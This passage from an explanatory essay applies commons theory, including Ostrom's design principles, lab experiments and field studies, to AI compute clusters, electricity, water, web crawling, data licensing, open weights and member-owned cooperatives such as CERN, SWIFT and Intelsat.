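| Use fines imposed by the experimenters, without talking | 37% | 9% |
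| Talk once, then use the imposed fines | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once and choose their own fines | 93% | 90% |

When players could not talk, the groups did even worse than the 40% expected from self-interested players. EconPort notes that individuals did not all invest the predicted 8 tokens. Talking helped a great deal, although nobody could enforce a promise and players saw only the group's total. When the total was too high, players scolded whoever was responsible, without knowing who it was, and often brought the total back down.

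A player who fined another also had to pay. Players who could not talk to each other used fines so often, sometimes in revenge, that the cost wiped out the benefit. Groups that talked and then adopted their own system of fines rarely had to use it. This resembles Hardin's mutually agreed coercion, except that the users agreed on it without a government.

Only a few groups chose their own fines, and they may already have been more cooperative. Groups that talked once and rejected fines got 56%. The general pattern is more secure because, according to Janssen, Lee and Tyson, researchers have replicated the effects of talk and costly fines in other laboratory games. Ostrom and others later used a game in which players move around a screen collecting tokens. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports the main result.

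Juan-Camilo Cardenas and two colleagues (2000) ran a similar game with Colombian villagers who used local forests. In five villages the players could talk to each other, and in five others the researchers imposed the best limit on cutting, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Villagers under the imposed limit took more wood than those who only talked.

These results are encouraging for a group of university laboratories but less so for AI companies. Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins (1984) found that oil companies drilling into the same field cooperated voluntarily only when there were fewer than five of them. Competing companies that meet to decide how much each will use may also break antitrust law, which would rule out the remedy that worked best in the laboratory experiments.

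### Chips, power and water

A private cluster is not a common-pool resource, because its owner can refuse customers. This is true even when the queue is long, just as a full restaurant with a queue can still turn people away.

Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) warn in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that limited energy, network capacity and computing power will lead companies to restrict access to AI. They imagine 1.47 billion phones each making 60 AI requests a second, or 88 billion requests a second. Sixty a second looks far too high for an ordinary phone, but the general worry about scarcity is reasonable. However, a scarce supply that its owner sells by the hour is still a private good, and people who are left without access need lower prices or a right to service.

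*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) argues that data, compute, models, shared knowledge and energy can each be treated as a commons because people use up something in every one of them. This is true, and a community could run any of these layers, since the paper distinguishes a commons by who makes the decisions. However, only some of them would be common-pool resources, which must also be hard to keep people out of, as a fishery is.

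A shared public cluster becomes a common-pool resource among its members. Suppose fifty university teams may all use it for free, and one team leaves eight chips reserved over a weekend in case it needs them. That team gets the whole benefit of having chips ready, while the other 49 bear nearly all of the delay. The administrator could cut the team off much more easily than anyone could stop a fishing boat, but the team has a right to use the cluster, so the members need a rule about idle chips.

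The electricity grid comes closer to being a common-pool resource. A utility can delay connecting a new data centre, but normally has to supply it once it is connected. All customers rely on the same reserve of power stations for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., pays power stations to be available at those times. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 bill to data centres, and households paid part of it. A tariff like Ohio's, which makes data centres pay for the power they sign up for, moves some of that cost back to them.

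Whether a data centre's water is a common-pool resource depends on where it comes from. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. A city can refuse to supply a customer, so water from its pipes is excludable. An aquifer is closer to a common-pool resource, because anyone with land above it may be able to drill a well. Ostrom's early research was on a coastal basin in California where water companies, cities and oil companies had pumped so much groundwater that seawater was coming in. The users met in a water association, fought in court and eventually sponsored a special district to refill the basin. A data centre with its own well could take part in such an arrangement like any other user, provided that the others knew how much it pumped. The Dalles, however, went to court to keep Google's water use secret before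 releasing the figure.

### Websites and AI crawlers

AI crawlers are programs that copy web pages in bulk, either to train models or to answer users' questions. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the total bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. Automated programs made up about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Human readers mostly want popular pages, and the foundation stores copies of those pages near the readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres.

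Small organisations have the same trouble. Read the Docs, which hosts instructions for open-source software, said one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024, costing it more than $5,000.

Web crawling closely resembles grazing on Hardin's shared pasture. The crawler's owner gets all the benefit of a fresh copy and pays almost none of the website's bill. Crawling leaves the articles intact but reduces the server capacity available to other visitors. Website owners can publish a file to ask that crawlers stay away, but the file cannot block them, and some operators disguise their crawlers as ordinary browsers.

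Excluding AI crawlers from websites is becoming easier. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawlers per page. Wikimedia sells companies a faster feed of its articles, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among its customers. If such methods work, server capacity will become an ordinary private good again. But a small developer or an archive may not be able to pay, and a filter aimed at the largest crawlers can easily block theirs too.

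### Why people call data a commons

Data and model weights, unlike fish stocks, are not common-pool resources, because copying does not use them up. Diane Coyle's *Common governance of data* (2020) therefore calls the commons "a metaphor rather than an analytical construct" when applied to data. Limiting how much people may copy would waste a naturally plentiful resource.

Knowledge commons pose a different problem because they need rules that encourage contributions more than rules that limit use. Charlotte Hess and Ostrom (2007) argued that people use up the servers that hold shared knowledge and the labour that keeps it accurate. Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg (2014) added that the community often creates the resource by sharing, whereas fish exist without anyone creating them. Gardner, Ostrom and Walker had already observed, in *The Nature of Common Pool Resource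 Problems*, that the problem of the commons was a family of separate problems.

Contributions to a shared resource can fall even when nobody damages what is already there. Maria del Rio-Chanona and two colleagues (2024) studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen by about 25% relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. The old answers were still there, but fewer people were writing the new ones that future models will need to learn about new software.

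Open weights also need upkeep, even though the file does not wear out. Somebody has to host it, fix the software that runs it and eventually train a replacement that covers recent events. Tests for AI models differ because copying can use them up. Once the questions are in the training data, a high score may only mean that the model was trained on the answers.

Coyle still thinks Ostrom's work, including her eight design principles for lasting commons, is the right place to start with data. But Ostrom mostly studied groups small enough for members to watch one another, while a health dataset may describe millions of people, who have to trust an institution to act for them. They may also want to keep some records private, so wider access is not always an improvement, even though copying data costs almost nothing.

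### When too many owners can say no

The law professor Michael Heller described the opposite problem in 1998. In Moscow after the end of communism, many shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several bodies had rights over each shop, such as the right to lease it or to receive the rent, and each could block a tenant. Heller called this underuse the tragedy of the anticommons, in contrast to the overuse of Hardin's pasture.

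James Buchanan and Yong Yoon (2000) showed that the two problems can be mathematically symmetrical. Suppose a user needs permission from n owners, each of whom sets a separate fee, and demand falls steadily as the total fee rises. Together, the owners collect 4n / (n + 1)² of what a single owner would, the same formula as in the token game. Eight owners collect about 40% of what one owner would and sell less than a quarter as many permissions, because each ignores the customers the other seven lose when it raises its fee.

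A training dataset can have millions of owners. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) found that in a single year, websites had used their crawler instructions to completely close off about 5% of C4, a widely used collection of web text, including over a quarter of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The websites' terms of service restricted 45%. These restrictions affect careful developers most, because a less scrupulous company can ignore them and defend that choice in court. The Swiss universities that built Apertus respected the restrictions, even for pages collected before they were in place.

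Evidence from biology suggests that people often get around legal blocks. Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in 1998 that overlapping patents could hold up medical research. John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen (2005) surveyed academic researchers and found that patents had seriously delayed almost none of them, largely because they did not check for patents. But nearly a fifth of their requests for physical materials, such as cell lines, were refused. Similarly, AI developers can ignore a legal threat more easily than a technical block on their crawlers. As technical blocks improve, the anticommons could become a bigger problem for AI.

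Radio stations have long bought one licence from a collecting society that represents thousands of songwriters, instead of bargaining with each of them. A similar society for text could make licensing practical, although it would have market power and might charge more than a university can afford.

### Whether open weights spread control

Publishing a model's weights removes one owner's veto over its use. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that open models could therefore reduce market concentration and distribute power. Narechania and Sitaraman think such claims go too far. (Open weights also put dangerous abilities in more hands, which is a separate objection.)

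AI systems called "open" are open to different degrees, and some licences stop users from challenging the original owner. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, a condition that affected its largest rivals but not small businesses.

Their main argument is about the layers underneath, where open models still depend on a few suppliers. A cloud company can favour its own model, bundle it with other services, or copy what an open-source developer has built. In 2019 Amazon launched a database service modelled on the open-source MongoDB. MongoDB's yearly revenue has since grown from under $300 million to over $2 billion, so copying does not always destroy the original. However, MongoDB sells much of its service through the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

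Narechania and Sitaraman also mention that Linux, the free operating system, never seriously challenged Windows on desktop computers. This example is less convincing, because Linux runs most of the world's cloud servers. The cloud is a better example for their argument about the lower layers, because a few companies came to own the machines even though the software was free and very widely used.

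A dominant company can use openness to strengthen its own position. Google gave away Android and attracted many developers to build for it. Meta released PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build models, and can easily adopt what they make with it. Meta transferred PyTorch to an independent foundation in 2022, so it no longer controls the project alone, but it still benefits from others' work.

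Open weights can be useful without spreading every kind of control. Someone with a copy can inspect the model, change it and move it to another host. The original owner cannot secretly weaken that copy or raise its price. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms for property rights, the user gains access, withdrawal and much of the management of that copy, but cloud companies keep the right to exclude people from the chips.

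How much this matters depends on the size of the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the file alone takes 13 chips. At the hypothetical $2.54 per chip-hour used earlier, renting them for a year would cost about $290,000. A group of hospitals could afford that and choose among several hosts, but a family could not. A much smaller model can run on a home computer without a cloud company.

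Open weights therefore limit the power of the company that trained the model more than the power of whoever owns the chips. They would work better if cloud companies also had to rent chips to all customers on equal terms.

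## Ostrom's design principles applied to shared compute

Research teams that share a free cluster have to agree on how to handle idle chips, inflated requests and members who break the rules. Farmers who share a canal have similar arguments. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared groups that had looked after shared water, pasture, forests and fishing grounds, some for centuries, with groups that had failed to do so. The lasting arrangements differed in their exact rules but shared eight features, which she called design principles.

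### The eight principles at work

Two of Ostrom's cases show all eight design principles. Farmers on the plain around Valencia, in eastern Spain, have shared the River Turia through eight canals since the Middle Ages. Pasadena, near Los Angeles, and its neighbours take groundwater from the Raymond Basin, and by the 1930s they were pumping it out faster than rain and streams replaced it.

1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Pasadena sued the other large pumpers in 1937, and state engineers then mapped the basin and worked out who was pumping how much.
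2. **Rules that suit the place, with costs that match benefits.** Valencia's farmers take water in turn and pay for the canal's upkeep in proportion to the land they irrigate. In a drought, the crops most in need get water first.
3. **A say in the rules.** The Raymond Basin's users negotiated their own settlement, which cut pumping by about a third. All but one of them signed, and in 1944 a judge made it binding on everyone.
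4. **Monitors who answer to the users.** An official called a watermaster reports what each party in the basin pumps every year. In Valencia the next farmer in line does much of the watching, because a neighbour who takes too long delays everyone behind.
5. **Penalties that start small.** Guards in Castellón, north of Valencia, handed out many small fines in the fifteenth century. Ostrom estimated that recorded thefts came to under 1% of the occasions when a farmer could have stolen water.
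6. **Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.** Valencia's water court meets outside the cathedral every Thursday at noon. The judges are farmers whom the other farmers elect, nobody needs a lawyer, and the court normally rules the same day.
7. **Freedom to organise.** Outside authorities let users make their own rules. Spain's government accepts the Valencia court's rulings, and California's courts enforced the pumpers' settlement instead of writing a different one.
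8. **Small groups inside larger ones.** The pumpers manage the Raymond Basin, while a regional water district imports water from the Colorado River for much of Southern California.

A forest at Dhulikhel in Nepal lacked at least two of these. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes how the municipality banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected for animal bedding and firewood. The rule did not suit local life, so few people obeyed it. The local authorities paid the guards, and villagers had no part in supervising them. People were soon taking too much timber. At nearby Jylachitti, each household paid towards two guards, the villagers checked their work, and control of logging was better.

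### What the field evidence shows

Ostrom sorted the cases in her 1990 book into robust, fragile and failed. The robust ones met nearly all of her design principles, and none of the clear failures met more than three. The comparison was not an independent test, because she had drawn the principles partly from the same cases, and the sample was small.

Cox and his co-authors reviewed 91 later studies and scored each one's support for Ostrom's principles from 1 to 5. The average was 3.73. The 46 detailed case studies averaged 3.85, while nine mainly theoretical works averaged 2.33, so most of the criticism came from theory rather than fieldwork.

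The review also coded 77 individual cases. A case supports a principle if it succeeded with the principle in place or failed without it. The last column gives the ratio of supporting to contradicting cases.

| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
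| 2. Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| 2. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
| 4. Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| 4. Monitors answer to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| 5. Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| 6. Cheap dispute resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
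| 7. Freedom to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
| 8. Groups within groups | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

Ten of the 28 failures had monitors, but only one of nine had monitors who answered to the users. This suggests that having monitors matters less than having them answer to the users. The last two principles separated successes from failures less clearly, because most of the failures had them too. With so many cases having a principle and succeeding, chance alone would produce a ratio of about 1.3, so 2.0 is only modest support. The link between nesting and success also falls just short of statistical significance.

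Cox and colleagues split each of three principles in two. They separated the boundaries around users from those around the resource, fit with local conditions from the match between costs and benefits, and monitoring of users from monitoring of the resource. They also widened "local conditions" to include social ones, such as the villagers' customs at Dhulikhel.

#### What the counts cannot show

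Researchers had chosen which cases to write about, as with the inshore fishers in Ostrom's Nobel lecture, and a village whose arrangement collapsed quietly fifty years ago was probably never studied. Many of the studies came from a special library at Indiana University, where Ostrom and all three reviewers worked.

The studies also defined success differently. One author might look at the state of the forest and another at whether the villagers still cooperated. The reviewers accepted each author's verdict, even when they themselves read the evidence differently, and they did not have a second person code every case. Most studies did not mention every principle, so each row of the table draws on 22 to 63 of the 77 cases.

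The condition of a resource can also affect which rules a community adopts. One study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards once their forests were in trouble. Existing trust among a community's members may also make it easier both to write good rules and to avoid overuse. If so, copying the rules elsewhere would achieve less than the table suggests.

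*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) reports on 118 irrigation systems in Nepal. Fields at the far end of the canals, which get water last, produced the equivalent of 2.4 full seasons of crops a year under farmers' management and 1.8 under the government's. Government ownership and modern concrete works were each associated with less water reaching the far end, even after allowing for the system's size, slope and other water sources.

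At Chiregad, also in Nepal, the government replaced five farmer-run systems with a single modern one. The designers concentrated on the engineering and did not learn the farmers' rules. The new system never supplied more than two of the villages reliably. A ministry that buys a very good cluster and leaves the rules for later could make the same mistake.

These findings are reasonable evidence that the principles help, but not that any one of them is essential. Cox and his co-authors recommend treating the principles as probabilistic. For a shared cluster, they work best as a checklist.

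### The rules of the American and European programmes

NAIRR in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe answer the main questions in similar ways.

| | NAIRR Pilot | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply? | US-based researchers and educators | Researchers and companies in the EU and participating countries |
| Who gets time? | Projects that pass a monthly peer review | Companies with small requests after a quick check, larger projects after expert review |
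| Who monitors use? | Programme staff and the centres that own the machines | The centres that host the machines |
| What if someone breaks the rules? | The team can lose its access | The team can lose its access |
| Who can change the rules? | The National Science Foundation (NSF) and its partners | A board of the EU and participating countries |

An American team sends the NAIRR Pilot a project description of up to three pages. At least two reviewers read it, according to NAIRR Pilot slides from 2026, and a committee with a member from every organisation that provides resources matches the successful projects to machines. A team that wants extra time must explain how it used the time it had. The provider then decides whether to grant the request based on the team's progress and what is available, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

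When the AI factories opened to companies in 2025, EuroHPC offered up to 5,000 chip-hours for a first experiment, enough to keep 100 chips busy for about two days. It offered more experienced users up to 50,000 chip-hours through a faster route. Anyone who wanted more had to go through a fuller review.

Both programmes do well on clear boundaries. They can also monitor use easily, because the software that schedules jobs records every chip-hour, in more detail than a fishing association could expect of its own records. These records show that a chip was busy, but not whether it was running the job described in the proposal or whether the job was worth running.

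The programmes are much weaker on matching benefits to contributions, because users normally pay nothing. Davies and Vipra recommend that governments consider attaching conditions to access. A team that used 50,000 chip-hours might have to publish its training data or spend a few days reviewing other teams' requests. Resources other than chips also matter, because a cluster can run short of expert support staff before it runs short of chips. In *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom’s Principles to Data Commons Governance*, Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues (2021) ask groups that share data to write separate rules for money and for contributors' time.

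Neither programme gives its users control of the rules. Garrido-Merchán points out that administrators decide who is eligible for NAIRR and how much time they get. ACCESS, a related American programme through which researchers use university supercomputers, tightened its eligibility rules in September 2025 to follow the NSF's guidance. Its *Important update* (2025) said that project leaders needed a US-based institution and that all users needed an institutional email address. Existing projects kept their time, but unlike the pumpers in the Raymond Basin, the users had not negotiated the change.

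There is a case for this, since taxpayers fund the machines and users would probably vote to give themselves more resources. A programme could still let users elect a few members of the committee that matches projects to machines, or require a user vote on rules about queues and idle chips. The funder would keep control of the budget and eligibility.

### Dividing 1,000 chips among 20 groups

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 chips and 20 member groups (all the numbers are invented). Five large groups could each use 120 chips and fifteen small ones could each use 40, for a total of 1,200. A large group would pay up to $3 per chip per hour, and a small group up to $2.

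| Method | Chips for each large group | Chips for each small group | Money for each small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 100 | 33 | None |
| Equal shares with trading | 120 | 27 | Receives $47 an hour |
| Price | 120 | 27 | Pays $53 an hour |

**Peer review.** If the reviewers like every proposal, they can cut all requests by a sixth. A large group can get around this by asking for 240 chips instead of 120. It would then get 182, more than it can use, while the other large groups would drop to 91 each and the small ones to 30. If every group doubles its request, each gets the same number of chips as if none had, and the reviewers still don't know how many each group needs.

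A reviewer can ask for a test run to catch an inflated request. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) uses both technical and scientific review, and it also scales requests for AI chips. Review has other weaknesses. The people qualified to judge a proposal often work for a competing group, and a famous laboratory can afford a skilled proposal writer. Allocating compute by past use would be worse. California courts based water rights partly on past pumping, which gave landowners elsewhere a reason to pump more before anyone sued. Groups on a cluster would similarly run pointless jobs to secure larger allocations.

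**Equal shares with trading.** Each group starts with 50 chips. Each large group wants 70 more and buys them for $2 an hour, the price at which a small group will sell chips it could have used. Each small group sells 23, so it does less research but has money to spend on something else.

The easiest way to cheat is to register a fake second group. With 21 groups, each share is about 48 chips, and the fake group could make nearly $69,000 a month by selling all of its time. Somebody therefore has to check that each group exists and does research, which is an application of the first principle. Letting groups save their time creates another problem, because if they all save a tenth of it for five months before a big conference, they could demand 1,500 chips in the sixth.

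**Price.** The cluster sells to the highest bidders at a single price of $2, the price that fills it. The chips go to the same groups as they do with trading, but a small group is $100 an hour worse off because it starts with no chips. Higher bids may also reflect richer funders more than better research.

Bidders can manipulate the price by requesting fewer chips than they want. If the five large groups agree to request only 80 chips each, total requests are exactly 1,000, so nobody has to outbid anyone and the price falls to the minimum, say 50 cents. Each large group then buys 80 chips at 50 cents each. Since each chip is worth $3 to the group, it gains $200 an hour, compared with $120 when it bought 120 chips at $2. The cluster's income falls from $2,000 to $500 an hour.

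Peer review suits a research cluster best, because the other two methods use money to measure merit. But every group should get a small guaranteed share, so that one bad review does not stop its work. The cluster should also take back time that a group reserves but does not use, which discourages groups from asking for 240 chips when 120 would do.

### Penalties between a warning and expulsion

Garrido-Merchán's 2026 taxonomy of shared AI projects rates each of its five layers on Ostrom's eight principles, using a four-point scale. Graduated penalties are the least developed of the eight principles, and energy is the least developed layer. Most projects can do little to a member who breaks the rules except expel them. For example, hospitals can use federated learning to train a model together without pooling patient records. If one sends corrupted updates, the others can usually only exclude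 it.

All-or-nothing penalties work poorly because administrators are reluctant to close a professor's account over some idle chips, so small offences go unpunished.

Scheduling software already has something milder. In one version of the widely used Slurm scheduler, the part of a group's priority that depends on past use is

priority = 2^(−u/s)

where u is the group's recent share of the cluster's use and s is the share it is entitled to. A group that has used exactly its share scores 0.5, and one that has used double scores 0.25, so its jobs wait longer. The score recovers as the heavy use recedes into the past. This deals with overuse but not with dishonesty, because a group that lied in its proposal waits no longer than an honest one.

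A cluster could add penalties for idle reservations that increase with each offence. The first might bring an email, the second a week at the back of the queue, and the third the loss of the unused hours. Ruhaak and colleagues suggest considering intent and harm as well, so a student's programming error would not be treated the same as selling access to an outsider. Gradual penalties are less suitable for someone who uses the cluster to attack a hospital's computers, because a serious response should not have to wait for a third offence.

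The taxonomy identifies a real gap but does not show how much it matters. The ratings are Garrido-Merchán's own judgement, which he calls "a map, not a measurement". In the review of field studies, the evidence for graduated penalties was weaker than the evidence for monitors who answer to users or for benefits that match contributions. A cluster's designers might do better to address monitoring and the distribution of benefits first.

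He also argues that projects sharing several layers last longer than those sharing only one, which are fragile. For example, a group that shares data but has no chips still depends on a cloud company. This is plausible, but one of his main examples, BLOOM, cannot show that such institutions last. Volunteers trained this large open model on a French public supercomputer, and although the model is still available, the workshop that built it lasted only about a year.

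### The objection from scale

*Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) lists the features that Ostrom's cases shared. The resource covered a limited area, and its users numbered from tens to a few thousand. They knew they were using it, shared an interest in keeping it going and had a common culture. They could learn by trial and error because the resource recovered within a lifetime and behaved similarly from year to year.

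A national research cluster fits Ostrom's principles surprisingly well. Hundreds of teams use it under one legal system, and they all want it to keep running. They can learn from bad rules more easily than fishers can, because a bad rule wastes some chip time, whereas in a fishery it can destroy the stock, and a new rule can start the next month. The difficulty is paying for new chips every five years or so.

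AI infrastructure worldwide meets hardly any of the conditions on the list. Hundreds of millions of people use it. Much of the harm is a side effect that users never see, such as a higher electricity bill for a household near a data centre. The companies involved are very unequal rivals that operate under several legal systems.

That inequality weakens the users' reasons to cooperate. Some of the studies that Cox and his colleagues reviewed found that users who depended less on a resource, often because they had access to outside markets, took less care of it. A farmer in Valencia has no other river to use, but a company with its own data centres does not need a shared cluster, and if it dislikes one country's rules it can build in another.

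Ostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this in 1999. They gave six reasons why global resources are harder to manage: there are more people, their cultures differ, the resources affect one another, change is speeding up, treaties need every country's consent, and there is only one planet on which to make mistakes. Several of these reasons fit AI closely. AI capacity is doubling every seven months, so it would grow to about 35 times its size during three years of negotiating a rule. Requiring every country's consent also lets a country with many chips hold out for special treatment.

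Stern nevertheless thinks most of the principles carry over, both to global resources and to the risks of new technologies. He drops the principle of clear boundaries, which mean little for something like the atmosphere, and changes several others. He would let everyone affected by the rules help write them, not just users, as Ostrom proposed. He would also make monitors independent of the biggest users, who know most about what they are doing and have a reason to under-report it. He adds new principles too, including investing in science and planning for the rules to change. These changes are sensible for AI, but he had few successful global cases to draw on.

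#### The reply from nested institutions

In response to their own list, Ostrom and her co-authors proposed institutions nested at several levels, in which local groups keep their rules and larger bodies handle what the groups cannot. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* similarly argues that a global arrangement is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation. For compute, a university could manage its own queue, a national programme could share time among universities, and a body like EuroHPC could share the largest machines among countries. Garrido-Merchán considers EuroHPC the clearest existing example of nesting for compute.

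Separate groups can also try different rules, which makes it less likely that all of them fail together. If ten clusters share a new allocation rule that has a one-in-five chance of working badly, there is a one-in-five chance that all ten fail. The chance that all ten fail drops to about one in ten million if each cluster writes its own rule, with the same odds of working badly, and the risks are independent. The risks would not be fully independent, because the clusters would buy similar chips from the same suppliers and might copy one another's rules. But even partial independence makes it less likely that all ten fail, and the clusters that chose badly could learn from the rest.

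Nesting answers the objection well for public clusters within a country or the EU, where an existing higher authority can make members keep their agreements. It also addresses the problem of numbers, since a million users don't all have to meet together. However, nesting had the weakest support in the field evidence, and EuroHPC's levels consist of governments and computing centres, not users.

The reply is weaker on inequality. Stern warns that freedom for local groups can make things worse if they shift harm onto others, as a region might by welcoming data centres that drain a river shared with its neighbours. He suggests publicising good and bad conduct, because a large company may protect its reputation even where no regulator can reach it. That could persuade a cloud company to report its water use, though probably not to give up a tenth of its chips. When one pumper in the Raymond Basin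 refused to sign the settlement, a judge made it comply anyway, but no court could do the same to every large owner of AI chips.

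## Cooperatives and consortia owned by their members

Research groups that cannot make a large chip owner follow their rules can pool their money and buy chips themselves. They then own an enterprise with staff, debts and contracts, and must agree on who votes, who pays and what happens when a member leaves.

A cooperative is an enterprise that its users or suppliers own and control, usually with one vote each however much they buy. It returns any surplus to members in proportion to their purchases, whereas a company pays shareholders in proportion to their shares. A consortium is a group of organisations, often companies or governments, that pay for and control a project together but otherwise stay independent. Members' voting power often depends on how much they contribute.

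A cooperative belongs to its members. Valencia's farmers have a commons because they make the rules for a river that none of them owns, but if they bought a packing plant together, the plant would be a cooperative. A swimming club's pool also belongs only to the people who joined, whereas a council's pool is a public option that belongs to every resident, whether or not they swim.

### How member ownership has worked

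| Organisation | What it runs | Who votes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electric cooperatives | Local power lines | Customers, one vote each | Customers, with federal loans for building |
| London Internet Exchange | Switches where networks swap traffic | Member networks, one vote each | Members, by size of connection |
| guifi.net | Broadband in Catalonia | No general vote; a foundation looks after the rules | Whoever builds a link, and operators by use |
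| SWIFT | Payment messages between banks | Banks, with shares based on use | Banks, mostly per message |
| CERN | Particle accelerators | Member states, one vote each | Member states, by national income |
| Intelsat, from 1964 | Communications satellites | Members, by expected use | Members, in proportion to their shares |

#### Electricity

Around 1935 only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity. The federal government began lending cooperatives the money to build lines, and by the early 1950s about nine farms in ten had power. The cooperatives now serve 42 million people and return over $1.3 billion a year to their members, or about $31 for each person served, according to NRECA's *Electric Cooperative Fact Sheet*. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which favours local ownership, reported in 2016 that fewer than 10% of members voted in board elections at more than 70%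 of the cooperatives.

Many local cooperatives jointly own a larger one that supplies their power. NRECA's *We Are America's Electric Cooperatives* puts the number of these larger cooperatives at 64. According to the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the members of one, Tri-State in Colorado, signed contracts that require them to buy almost all their electricity from it through 2050. Such contracts help a cooperative borrow to build power stations, but also stop members from buying cheaper or cleaner power elsewhere.

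United Power, the largest member of the electric cooperative Tri-State, asked to leave. Tri-State calculated an exit fee of $1.6 billion, while United Power initially proposed $150 million (EUCI's *FERC sets exit fee formula*). Two smaller members had already paid $37 million and $136.5 million to leave (The Bond Buyer's *Exit fees steep for electric co-ops seeking cleaner power*). Tri-State wanted compensation for the revenue it would lose. The federal energy regulator, FERC, instead based the fee on United Power's share of the cooperative's debts and other obligations, which Tri-State (2024) put at $709 million. United Power left on 1 May 2024, and an appeals court upheld FERC's method in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *FERC Electricity Contract Exit Fee Calculations Upheld by Court* (2026)).

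#### Networks

Internet exchanges let networks pass traffic to each other directly instead of paying another company to carry it. Five British internet providers founded the London Internet Exchange in 1994, and a village provider still has the same vote there as Google. In 2017 the members rejected a new constitution after critics warned that it could let directors hide government surveillance orders from them. However, equal votes count for less when some members have alternatives to the exchange. Google and Netflix can run private links to the biggest internet providers, so they need the exchange less than the village provider does.

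In 2004 people in rural Catalonia started guifi.net by setting up their own wireless links, because telephone companies were slow to bring broadband. It had around 30,000 working nodes by the mid-2010s. It is closer to a commons than a cooperative, since participants own their equipment and let other people's traffic cross it. The network came under strain from businesses that sold internet access over it and used more of it than they had built. The foundation that looks after guifi.net now makes operators pay for the difference. If two operators use a €100,000 link equally, but one paid €80,000 towards it and the other €20,000, the second owes the first €30,000.

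A group of 239 banks founded SWIFT in 1973 as a Belgian cooperative, and more than 11,000 institutions now use it. It reallocates its shares every three years according to use, and the banks in each of the six countries with the most shares can nominate two of its 25 directors. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded payment data held at SWIFT's American data centre, and most customers learned of this from newspapers in 2006. European law required SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and seven Russian banks in 2022. Members could not prevent any of this by voting, because a cooperative has to obey the law wherever it operates. An AI consortium with all its data centres in the United States would be just as exposed to an order like the one Anthropic received in June.

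#### CERN

Twelve countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, and it now has 25 members. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has one vote, the same as Slovenia. Under the treaty, no country has to pay more than a quarter. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* lists the reasons a European network of AI laboratories gives for CERN's success, including stable public funding under a treaty, independence from industry and from any single country, and a governing council to which each country sends a scientist and a political delegate.

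Cost has been the main strain on CERN's membership. Spain left in the late 1960s and returned in 1983, and Austria announced in 2009 that it would leave but reversed the decision within two weeks. CERN could survive the loss of either, since neither paid a large share of the budget.

#### Intelsat

Intelsat is the closest of the six to a commercial AI project, because it developed a new technology, sold a service and paid its members a return. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to jointly own a worldwide satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that members received profits, satellite service and free access to the inventions. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build it. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every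 inhabited continent by 1969.

Votes followed expected telephone traffic. Forethought puts the United States' share at 60.1%, but it also says that new members could take up to 17% and that the American share could not fall below 50.5%, which implies a starting share of nearly 61%. Either figure let the United States block any decision. For fourteen important kinds of decision, it also needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5%, so those three countries and the United States could together overcome European opposition. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

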